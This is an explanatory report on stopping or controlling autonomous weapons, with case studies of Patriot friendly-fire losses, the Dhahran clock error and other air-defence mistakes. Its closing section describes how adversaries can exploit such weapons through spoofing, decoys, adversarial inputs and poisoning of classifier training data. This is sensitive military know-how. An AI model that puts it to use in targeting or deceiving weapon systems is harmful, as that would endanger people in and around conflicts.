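# Human control or full shutdown when an autonomous weapon may malfunction or be exploited

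## What are the ways to stop or control an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. Some have been in use for decades, including the Phalanx gun, which many navies mount on warships to defend against incoming missiles and aircraft. It can search for, track and shoot its targets by itself, as Saxon noted in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016). Such a weapon can malfunction, and because it acts on what its sensors detect, an enemy can also mislead it. An owner who suspects either problem can keep the weapon running under human supervision, switch it off, or destroy it.

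Suppose an air-defence battery guarding an air base has just fired at a friendly aircraft, and the crew does not know why. More friendly aircraft are flying home, and the crew has been warned that enemy missiles may be coming too. If the crew keeps the battery running and watches it more closely, the base keeps its defence, but the battery may shoot at the next friendly aircraft before anyone can stop it. The crew could instead deactivate the battery, using a command that a later command can reverse. This would protect the pilots from the battery but leave the base open to the missiles. Destroying the battery would protect the pilots from it permanently, but would also remove it from the defence against every later raid. Destruction therefore makes sense only if the crew has lost control of the battery or is about to lose it to the enemy. Deactivation and destruction both count as full shutdown.

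Air defences can shoot down the wrong aircraft or fail to stop the right one, and both happened in Kuwait during the same war. On the night of March 1, 2026, US Eastern time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. All six crew members ejected safely. Early in the war, an Iranian drone also evaded the defences and killed six American soldiers at a command centre in Kuwait, according to an Army inquiry reported in MPR News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026). The F-15 case is weak evidence about autonomy because CENTCOM did not say that an automatic mode played any part, and the defence publisher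 Janes carried a claim by Iranian pilots that a Kuwaiti fighter jet fired the shots.

### Who picks the target, and who can still stop the shot

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress. Much of the vocabulary comes from the US military. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human has selected. A specific group means something like a given formation of enemy tanks, not every tank of a certain model. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but it is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels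 of damage occur".

A second set of terms describes the person's role when the weapon fires. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire at a target until a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon fires and nobody can stop it. If the operator freezes, an on-the-loop weapon will still fire, whereas an in-the-loop weapon will not.

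Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised ones with a human on the loop. This match is too rough to show whether a person can stop a particular weapon. For example, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes the CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003. The bomb flies to a group of vehicles that a human has chosen and releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle. US policy classes it as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group, but the munitions strike within seconds of release, and no one approves or aborts the individual attacks.

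Robert Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, objects to any rule that would require such supervision. Watching one bomb's munitions would take 40 operators, and he expects that commanders would use unguided weapons instead and do more damage around the target. His objection seems fair for this bomb, but it also means that selecting a target is separate from being able to interrupt the attack. An owner deciding between supervision and shutdown needs to know whether the attack can be interrupted.

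Many weapons also change category while they are running. The American Patriot air-defence system and the Aegis combat system on warships have automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm human operators. Work writes that both can revert quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. A crew might approve each shot at the start of a raid, watch the system fire automatically ten minutes later, and go back to approving shots as friendly aircraft return.

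The mode sometimes depends more on policy than on engineering. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator on the loop. According to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which mode an owner uses. Israel Aerospace Industries told Saxon that a person always takes part when its Harpy missile acquires a target, but its promotional material described the missile as detecting and attacking enemy radars autonomously.

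The mode can also change without anybody choosing it. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight and detonate even after losing the radio signal. After that, no operator could have called off the attack. Speed has a similar effect. In 1983 the engineer Thomas Sheridan published a list of ten levels of automation, which Saxon reproduces. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, at level six the human can veto the action before the computer carries it out, and at level seven the computer acts and then informs the human. When a level-six system presents more engagements than its crew can read, it operates in practice at level seven.

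Saxon concludes that people are effectively out of the loop whenever a weapon reacts too fast for them to influence it. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, lawyers he quotes, argue that humans are never really out of the loop because they decide when and where to deploy the weapon and within what limits. Their argument concerns who is responsible for the attack, but it doesn't help the battery's crew, whose earlier decisions have already led to one shot at a friendly aircraft.

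### The interventions, from one vetoed shot to a withdrawn fleet

The crew and its commanders have several options between leaving the battery alone and destroying it. The table lists them roughly in order of severity.

| Intervention | What it needs | Can the owner reverse it? | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto one shot | A working link, and a person with time to act before launch | Yes, while the target stays in range | Cover against that one target |
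| Hold fire | A working link and software that responds to the order | Yes, at once | All fire from the weapon, though its sensors keep watching |
| Return to manual mode | Responsive software and a trained crew | Yes, at once | Speed, above all in a mass raid |
| Recall | A working link, responsive navigation and enough fuel | Yes, after a second journey | Cover over the area the weapon leaves |
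| Deactivate | A link and responsive software, or physical access to the power supply | Yes, after a restart and checks | All fire, and usually the sensors too |
| Self-neutralise | A built-in mechanism and a working trigger, with no link | Only by recovery and repair, if at all | The weapon, until repair or replacement |
| Self-destruct | A built-in destructive mechanism and a working trigger, with no link | No | The weapon, permanently |
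| Destroy from outside | The weapon's location and another weapon that can reach it | No | The weapon, and whatever the owner spends on destroying it |
| Withdraw the whole fleet | Authority over every unit and contact with each | Yes, but slowly | Cover everywhere the type was in use |

A veto can stop a weapon from firing, but it can't stop a missile already in the air unless that missile has its own link or destruct mechanism. Holding fire applies to every target at once and keeps the radar running, so the crew can still see a raid coming and warn people to take shelter. That is a large advantage over deactivation when a battery has just made one unexplained mistake.

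Manual mode is often a natural compromise between automatic operation and full shutdown, because the crew decides whether to fire. But it relies on the same radar and identification software as automatic mode. If a fault in either makes a friendly aircraft appear as an enemy missile, even a careful operator may approve the shot.

Weapons that travel, such as drones and uncrewed boats, can be recalled, but recall doesn't necessarily stop them from firing on the way back. Saxon gives the example of a weapon whose navigation subsystem changes its location because of bad weather while its weapon subsystem decides to launch an attack, each with its own degree of autonomy. An order to return might reach only the navigation subsystem. For similar reasons, INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, wants anyone who calls a system autonomous to specify which of its functions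 are autonomous and within what limits. It would also help if stop orders specified which functions they cover.

A crew can deactivate an autonomous weapon by command, but the order passes through a system they already suspect. Cutting the power by hand avoids the software but requires someone to stand next to the weapon. The crew also has to switch off whichever part is at fault. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. If that software is at fault and the crew switches off only one drone, it can still send the next drone to the same wrong target.

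It also matters who may order a weapon stopped. A June 2026 US presidential memorandum bars companies from disabling AI models the military has deployed, as Constantin reported in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (2026). A supplier that discovers a dangerous fault would have to persuade the military to act.

Self-neutralisation and self-destruction work without an operator. Both terms come from treaty law on landmines, which have nobody present to send a command. A self-neutralising weapon makes itself inoperable but stays intact, which spares people nearby an explosion but may let the enemy recover it. A self-destructing weapon leaves less behind but may injure anyone close to it. In both cases, someone must choose the trigger in advance, such as a timer or a lost communications link, without knowing the circumstances in which it will act. Landmine law also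 covers self-deactivation, in which a weapon becomes inoperable because a part it needs, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted. This limits how long the weapon stays dangerous but is of little use when it must be stopped immediately.

The American LOCAAS, a small missile for hunting mobile missile launchers, relied on such limits. It could fly out as far as 70 miles and search 62 square miles, attacking whatever matched its library of approved targets. Defence officials worried that the risk of it attacking a person or object its operators did not mean to attack (an "unintended engagement") was too high, especially as the search grew longer or wider. A data link would have let operators intervene, but it would also have added cost and, according to Work, new operational vulnerabilities. The Pentagon never fielded the weapon.

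When nobody can reach the weapon to cut its power, destroying it from outside is the only way to stop it that doesn't depend on its communications link, its software or a built-in device. This can still be hard. For example, an air-defence battery is designed to shoot down incoming missiles, and in automatic mode it might well shoot down a missile its owner fires to destroy it.

Withdrawing the whole fleet is the way to stop a common-mode failure, in which one fault makes many copies of a system fail in the same way. The owner can reverse a withdrawal, unlike self-destruction, but in the meantime it leaves more people undefended than losing any single battery would. An owner who considers only whether a step is reversible will therefore underestimate the harm of withdrawal. Similar reasoning about shooting less appears in the directive's glossary, which defines minimising failures as reducing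 unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging anything.

### Malfunction or exploitation

Which of these steps will help depends partly on whether the system malfunctioned or was exploited. A malfunctioning system departs from its design, while an exploited one works as designed on inputs that an enemy chose. The battery might have fired because a coding error made it record the friendly aircraft as flying at the speed of a ballistic missile. Or the enemy might have spoofed the battery, meaning fed it false signals that it processed as real, so that the aircraft met every condition the designers had set for a hostile target.

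The directive counts both malfunction and exploitation as "failure", along with human error, jamming, decoys and cyber-attack. This is reasonable for a policy meant to prevent unintended engagements, since the pilot is in the same danger either way. But the remedies differ. A restart or a new part may fix a malfunction. After an exploitation there is nothing to repair, so the battery will restart normally and make the same mistake when the same signals arrive. The enemy can also choose the moment, for instance just before a missile raid, and can try the same trick on every battery of that type. The crew then needs a source of information that the enemy has not tampered with, or a change to the rules the battery uses to identify targets.

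Malfunction and exploitation are harder to separate in software than in machinery. Saxon points out that software fails "in a conceptual sense", by carrying out instructions that turn out to be wrong, rather than by breaking. A battery with a coding error still does what its code prescribes, so "design" has to mean what the designers intended the system to do. Otherwise, no software fault would count as a malfunction. If an intruder rewrites the targeting code, the system departs from its design, so its behaviour is a malfunction even though an enemy caused it. The crew should then expect a restart to fail if the altered code is still in place, and should be wary of sending stop orders through the same software.

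In the first minutes, the crew will often be unable to tell a malfunction from an attack. A false track caused by a bug can look identical on the screen to one caused by a spoofed signal, and the instruments that might distinguish them may be part of the suspect system. Recorded data, wreckage and other units' logs provide better evidence, but the crew won't have them while missiles may be in flight. The crew also has to rule out more ordinary explanations. Work lists faulty design, inadequate testing, poor training, operator error and bad intelligence as possible causes of an unintended engagement, along with malfunction, hacking and spoofing.

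Recent investigations give some idea of how long it can take to learn what went wrong. When an American F-16 went down on December 4, 2026, the US military took two days to say that another American aircraft had targeted it, according to KSL's *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting' by another US aircraft*. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets and destroyed one, as Task & Purpose reported. The Navy released its findings almost a year later, and they pointed to insufficient joint training, weak internal checks and a lack of cohesion among units, according to Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*. People were at the controls in both cases, and investigators could question them. With an autonomous weapon, investigators would depend far more on what the machine had recorded. The directive's definition of failure covers any "actual or perceived" loss of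 function, and the battery's crew can act only on a perceived one.

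## What happened when automated weapons failed in service?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the commanders of American Patriot batteries faced much the same choice as the crew of the imagined air base battery. A Patriot had shot down a friendly aircraft and more were flying, but Iraq was still launching ballistic missiles. The commanders ordered a partial shutdown in which the batteries would keep tracking targets with their launchers on standby. Eleven days after the first loss, a Patriot operating under this order shot down a second friendly aircraft.

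The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), a mostly personal account by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where traffic is heavier and harder to identify, and the Army fielded it in 1984 with guidance not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in each step of an engagement.

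### The Tornado

Late on March 22, 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The missile struck at just under 18,000 feet and killed both crew members. The British board of inquiry, which reported in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), had access to the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder, and British and American witnesses.

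The battery's crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, appeared on their display. It seemed to be heading toward them. They sent the track an electronic query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. Scharre (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a person authorised this shot, so the Patriot had a human in the loop when it killed the Tornado's crew.

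The symbol was wrong because the Patriot's computer classified missiles partly by their flight profile. Its criteria were broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The identification query should have corrected the mistake. Coalition aircraft carried identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that automatically answers a coded signal. The battery could send the encrypted query, Mode 4, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew could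 reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board suspected that this isolation made the codes harder to obtain. The isolation also left the crew without a wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown them that a friendly aircraft was coming in to land.

The board called this "autonomous" operation because the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not because the weapon was choosing its own targets. The word is also ambiguous in an Army briefing on lessons from the war, which urged "every effort" to avoid "autonomous fire units". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) presents this as advice against automatic mode, which the briefing also gave, but the phrase could equally be a warning about isolated batteries. The difference affects the remedy, since an isolated battery needs a radio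 and a battery in automatic mode needs someone to change the mode.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the missile had been real, the crew could have died waiting. The crew might also have switched off the radar, since an anti-radiation missile needs a signal to follow, but the battery could not then have detected the ballistic missiles it was there to stop.

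US Central Command gave a simpler explanation. It blamed the Tornado's failed IFF equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British findings are more useful to anyone deciding what to switch off. Repairing one aircraft's transponder would have left the same loose criteria in other Patriot computers, which could have misclassified the next aircraft that descended with a faulty transponder. This was a common-mode failure, and the Army had already seen signs of it. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that the Patriot had misclassified targets in a series of operational tests. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the Army did not include it in operators' training.

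### A radar hit by its own side

On March 24 an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery, believing the battery's radar had targeted the plane. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report reposted by NBC News Clone. Government Executive adds that the crew had left the battery on automatic while they took cover, and that its radar had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy.

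The F-16 pilot shut down the Patriot battery's radar from outside, with no control over the weapon and no time to contact the people who had it. The pilot may not have known whose weapon it was. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote that the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". The attack removed a danger to aircraft, but also a radar from the defence against Iraqi missiles. Some pilots had few regrets. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes one who complained that Patriots had been locking on to F-16s regularly and added: "That's one radar they can't target us with any more."

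### How the standby order failed

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. Hawley writes that they apparently wanted a "second look" before the system could engage. But the batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the computer still selected targets and only the standby setting kept it from firing.

On April 2, Patriot units supporting the Army's advance near Karbala detected what seemed to be an Iraqi ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare for a shot. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. Two missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

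A partial shutdown, standby, was in force before the second loss and blocked the launch until someone lifted it. But standby left the decision to fire with the computer, so the order ending it was also an order to fire. If the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, the same order would have prepared the launchers and left the decision to fire to a person. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Central Command said that staff had violated procedures for obtaining launch status, but its public summary did not explain how.

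The officer could still have aborted the missiles in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so, but Hawley considered a reprimand unwarranted and a product of hindsight. White's father said the missiles destroyed the jet less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch, which supports Hawley's view. Central Command eventually decided against any disciplinary action.

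Investigators have disagreed about what the Patriots detected. In Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook White's aircraft for a missile, and each report made the others more confident. Hawley's 2007 study also described the jet as misclassified. By 2017 he said instead that radar interference had created a track where there was no object, and that the interceptors, finding no missile when they switched on their own seekers, locked on to a nearby jet. Scharre considers this possible but says it is still unknown why the missiles hit the F/A-18.

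The remedy depends on which account is right. Better identification of aircraft could have saved White if the computer was tracking his jet, but might have done nothing if it was tracking interference. On either account, the crews gave the second battery's report too much weight, because two Patriots with the same software and similar radars can make the same mistake.

### What it cost to take the Patriot out of the war

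After White's death the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to engage anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request it. Hawley judges that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight".

Until then the Patriots had protected people effectively. The Defense Science Board found that they had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine missiles caused any damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Air Force's restriction gave up most of that protection for the rest of the campaign. It did no harm only because, as Hawley says, there were luckily no more ballistic missiles to shoot. That outcome depended on Iraq not firing again, so we can learn little from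 it about whether the decision was a good one.

Trench Art reports that commanders took a milder option, barring Patriot crews from using fully automatic modes and telling pilots to rely on the unencrypted IFF code, which had proved more reliable. The Defense Science Board's figures suggest that crews could have coped with more manual control. The Army had designed the Patriot's automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks, but this war brought nine missile engagements in 30 days, amid about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Manual control would still have carried some risk, because each missile left the crew very little time, but crews would seldom have faced too many simultaneous targets to handle manually.

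The Army later changed the chain of command for firing decisions. It also began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them how to question the computer's classifications. The Air Force kept its restriction after the war, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that it still held authority over any Patriot shot.

### Dhahran, 1991: a battery that needed a restart

On February 25, 1991, twelve years before the Tornado incident, the Patriot battery protecting an air base near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an American barracks, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97 people, the latter figure according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), congressional auditors at the General Accounting Office traced the failure to an arithmetic error that grew the longer the computer stayed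 on.

The Patriot's clock counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a target would appear next, the computer had to convert this count into a number with a fractional part, which it could store in only 24 bits. The conversion lost about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second on the clock. After 100 hours, the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, and the error had reached about a third of a second.

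A Scud covers hundreds of metres in a third of a second. Once the radar had detected a possible Scud, the computer calculated a "range gate", the area of sky where the missile should next appear, and ignored everything outside it. The distance by which the gate was misplaced is roughly

shift = target speed × clock error.

The auditors' figures imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, which gives a shift of nearly seven metres per hour of operation.

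| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Data from Israel showed that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials in the Patriot programme said that the system would lose track of a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent, which would take about 20 hours at that rate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

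This failure is an unusually strong case for a brief shutdown. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and would have cleared the error by setting the clock back to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 20 per cent and left the battery unable to fire for around 0.3 per cent of the time. Six batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and seaports, so crews could perhaps have staggered their restarts to keep some cover throughout.

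Nobody told the crew to do it. The Army received the Israeli data on February 11 and released corrected software on February 16. On February 21 it sent users a message warning that "very long run times" could affect targeting, but did not say how long was too long, because officials assumed that no one would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

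The Army might have understood the fault sooner if American commanders had been less afraid of shutdowns. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and the commanders refused to use portable ones because they believed the recorders might make the system shut down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them, which is how the Army learned of the problem. Each software update during the war also meant shutting a battery down for at least an hour or two.

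Closer supervision would not have helped at Dhahran, because the computer had lost track of the Scud and there was no shot for an operator to approve or veto. Nor would anyone have found the fault by checking that the battery was switched on and apparently working. Restarting a suspect system fixes only some faults. A restart would have cleared the Dhahran error, which built up with running time, but it would not have helped the Patriot that shot down the Tornado, because its classification criteria would have stayed the same.

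### The Stark and the Vincennes

Two American warships in the Persian Gulf made opposite mistakes 14 months apart. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The crew had not activated the ship's Phalanx gun, a fire-control radar was on standby, and the Stark never fired a weapon. According to Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026), a retrospective on an air-defence website, the officer responsible for the ship's defence had not tracked the jet adequately, and an American radar aircraft had designated it friendly.

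The attack on the Stark shows how much harm can result when a defence is inactive, though it is less clear that the Phalanx would have saved the ship. Norsk Luftvern also says the Iraqi pilot's approach exploited blind spots in the Stark's weapons. A crew that believed the jet was friendly also had no obvious reason to switch on a gun that might shoot at it.

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner bound for Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, and the captain authorised the attack. The Navy's investigators later found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing. The crew had misread or misreported the data while under attack.

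The Aegis had measured only the airliner's movement, and knowing that an aircraft is climbing doesn't establish whose it is. The Patriot computer also had a good measurement of the Tornado's flight path but misclassified the aircraft. The two ships are therefore weak evidence that people should have left more to their machines. The Vincennes is stronger evidence that requiring human approval doesn't ensure that the person approving will notice what the sensors show. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines Flight 655 alongside two later cases of this kind, the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020.

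### The South African gun accident

In October 2007, during a South African Army exercise at Lohatlha, a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun fired out of control, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. The evidence that automation was to blame is poor, although commentators often cite the accident as an early case of a robot weapon killing its own side. Early press reports suggested a computer fault, but officials later blamed a mechanical failure. Accounts also differ over whether the gun was in manual or automatic mode, and whether it fired a short burst or emptied its magazines.

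These details determine what could have stopped the accident. If a mechanical part failed while the gun was in manual mode, the computer had not selected the soldiers as targets, so requiring human approval for each target would have made no difference. If the gun fired only a short burst, nobody could have reached a switch in time. Keeping people out of the gun's possible line of fire would have protected them in every account of the accident. It is therefore better evidence about safety distances on a firing range than about autonomous targeting.

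### From the Red Sea to the Gulf, 2024 to 2026

The USS Gettysburg's attack on two American jets in December 2024 resembles the Patriot losses more closely. The cruiser was escorting an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea and had been defending the group against missiles and drones from Yemen's Houthi movement. Its crew mistook F/A-18s returning to the carrier for incoming anti-ship missiles. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and another narrowly missed a second aircraft. The crew decided to fire, and Navy investigators judged the captain's decision wrong given the information available to the ship. They also found problems with the ship's IFF equipment, a safeguard that had also failed to protect the Tornado's crew 21 years earlier.

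The fighting with Iran in 2026 has produced more losses but no public findings of similar quality. A Congressional Research Service count lists the three American F-15Es that went down over Kuwait in March as losses to friendly fire, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026). One of the pilots who ejected was shot down again within about a month, this time by an Iranian missile over Iran, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026).

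Laird (2026), in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, writes that Kuwaiti operators, working from a cluttered radar picture, mistook the F-15s for incoming Iranian missiles. A Defense Daily article of the same title says that the operators followed their procedures correctly, but that the procedures assumed a shared allied picture of the airspace that did not exist. This is plausible, since the British board and the Defense Science Board both found that isolated batteries contributed to the mistakes of 2003. But Laird also states that the aircraft were not hit, which contradicts Central Command and the congressional count. His account of what the operators saw needs better support, especially since some press reports blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet instead.

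The F-16 that another American aircraft targeted on December 4 is a different case because no ground-based air defence was involved. Abraham counts four American fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in the war. In their statements, military officials have not tied any of these losses to an automatic mode, and the total shouldn't be used as a failure rate for automated weapons.

### The engagements nobody investigated

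Inquiries begin with a loss, so they provide little evidence of how often a weapon works. The Patriot's record in 2003 is unusually well documented, but its error rate still depends heavily on what one counts. Hawley (2007) counted 11 engagements by American Patriots, two of which hit friendly aircraft, and called that 18 per cent rate unacceptable. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, however, so the Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights.

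Both figures are correct, but a pilot needs to know how likely a flight is to be shot down by a friendly missile, while a commander deciding whether to let a battery fire needs to know how often its target is a friend. The two figures can differ this much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. At that ratio, a system that intercepts every enemy missile and wrongly shoots at only one friendly flight in 20,000 will still destroy about two friendly aircraft for every nine missiles it stops.

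Counts of successes are even less reliable. After the 1991 war, the military and the Patriot's manufacturer claimed success rates of up to 80 per cent, but NBC News Clone reports that congressional auditors later found it had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds. The same report quotes officials who said Patriots downed at least ten of the 17 missiles fired at Kuwait in 2003, while the Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of missiles threatening defended areas.

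There is no count of how many mistaken tracks crews noticed and refused to shoot, which is the number that matters most for human supervision. There are hints that mistakes were common. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of "close calls" in automatic mode during the 1991 war, and Scharre notes that Patriot batteries repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. The F-16 pilots' complaint in 2003 suggests that radars locked on to friendly aircraft far more often than batteries fired at them. But a lock may have ended without a launch because an operator caught the error, the computer corrected itself, or the launchers were on standby.

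Scharre argues that human control limited the damage in 2003 because crews could halt the Patriot once they realised it was making mistakes, whereas a fully autonomous version might have kept firing. This seems right, but the crew that shot down the Tornado didn't realise its mistake at the time, and commanders ordered the launchers to standby only after an aircraft had been lost. How much supervision helped overall depends on how many false tracks Patriot crews rejected for each one they fired on. The inquiries don't show this, because nobody investigates a shot that a crew decided not to take.

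## How can an adversary exploit a weapon's own logic?

The Patriot losses of 2003 were accidental, but an enemy who learned the criteria the Patriot's computer used to classify the Tornado as a missile could try to cause such a mistake deliberately.

An enemy can exploit a weapon by breaking into its system or feeding it false data. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* adds "behavioral hacking", in which the enemy only takes advantage of the weapon's predictable behaviour. If the battery guarding the air base fires at every object on a ballistic path, an enemy could make the battery empty its launchers by firing cheap rockets without warheads at the base.

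### From the sensor to the launcher

Before the battery fires, its radar has to detect an object, its computer has to classify it, and a rule has to turn that classification into an engagement. An enemy can interfere at each step, and long before the battery reaches the field.

Sensors are the easiest part of a weapon for an enemy to reach because they have to accept signals from outside. The enemy can deploy decoys, real objects that resemble something else, or transmit false signals. Mobile weapons are also vulnerable to false navigation signals, since a drone that computes the wrong position will fly to the wrong place even if everything else works.

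An enemy can also fool image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures which colours, textures and shapes go with which object. The enemy can search for patterns that push the result towards the wrong label. Researchers call these adversarial inputs. A person looking at one may see only a truck with an odd sticker on it.

The enemy can also corrupt the classifier's training images, which is called data poisoning. If enough images show tanks with a certain mark labeled "civilian vehicle", the classifier may learn to give that label to any tank with the mark, and the weapon would spare it. The classifier could still pass its acceptance tests, because the testers would have no reason to include the mark. An enemy who tampers with the software, directly or through a supplier, can change the weapon's behavior even more freely. One who seizes the control link can issue orders, including a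 forged order to stop.

There is little public evidence of such deep intrusions into weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* describes two cases from American drone operations. In 2009 militants in Iraq used off-the-shelf software to download live, unencrypted video, and in 2011 a virus recorded the keystrokes of pilots flying Predator and Reaper drones from a base in Nevada. Both were serious lapses, but there is no sign that either gave an outsider control of an aircraft.

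An enemy might want the weapon to miss, hit the wrong target, waste its ammunition, or lose its owner's trust and be switched off. Each goal calls for a different method. Hiding a tank from a drone takes a pattern on the tank. To get an air-defense battery to shoot down a friendly aircraft, the enemy has to make the aircraft look hostile while its crew are trying to make it look friendly. Wasting the battery's ammunition takes little precision, only more decoys than it can shoot at without running short. To get the battery switched off, the enemy has to convince its crew or their commanders that it is unsafe.

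### Spoofing and decoys in the war in Ukraine

The strongest evidence comes from Ukraine, where both sides have used false signals on a large scale. Russia's Shahed drones are not autonomous weapons, since they typically fly to coordinates that a person sets before launch. But they rely on satellite navigation and often have nobody to correct it. John Hardie, an analyst at a Washington think tank, told Euronews (2024) that Ukraine feeds the drones false positions, and that this gets past their anti-jamming protection because nothing in the signal reveals the change.

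On November 26, 2024, Russia launched 188 of these drones. Ukraine's air force said it shot down 76 and diverted another 95 by spoofing, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. If so, false signals stopped more drones than aircraft, guns and missiles did. The air force had an interest in reporting a high figure, and some drones that vanish from radar may have crashed. But the spoofing claim has some outside support. UNITED24 Media also reported that Hajun, an independent Belarusian monitoring group, counted 38 Russian drones entering Belarus on November 24 and 25. Russia had no obvious reason to send them over an ally's territory.

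A defender who spoofs an armed drone may move the danger to people in a country outside the war. Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Toward Finland* relays a British newspaper's report that Russian spoofing has sent Ukrainian drones towards Finland and the Baltic states.

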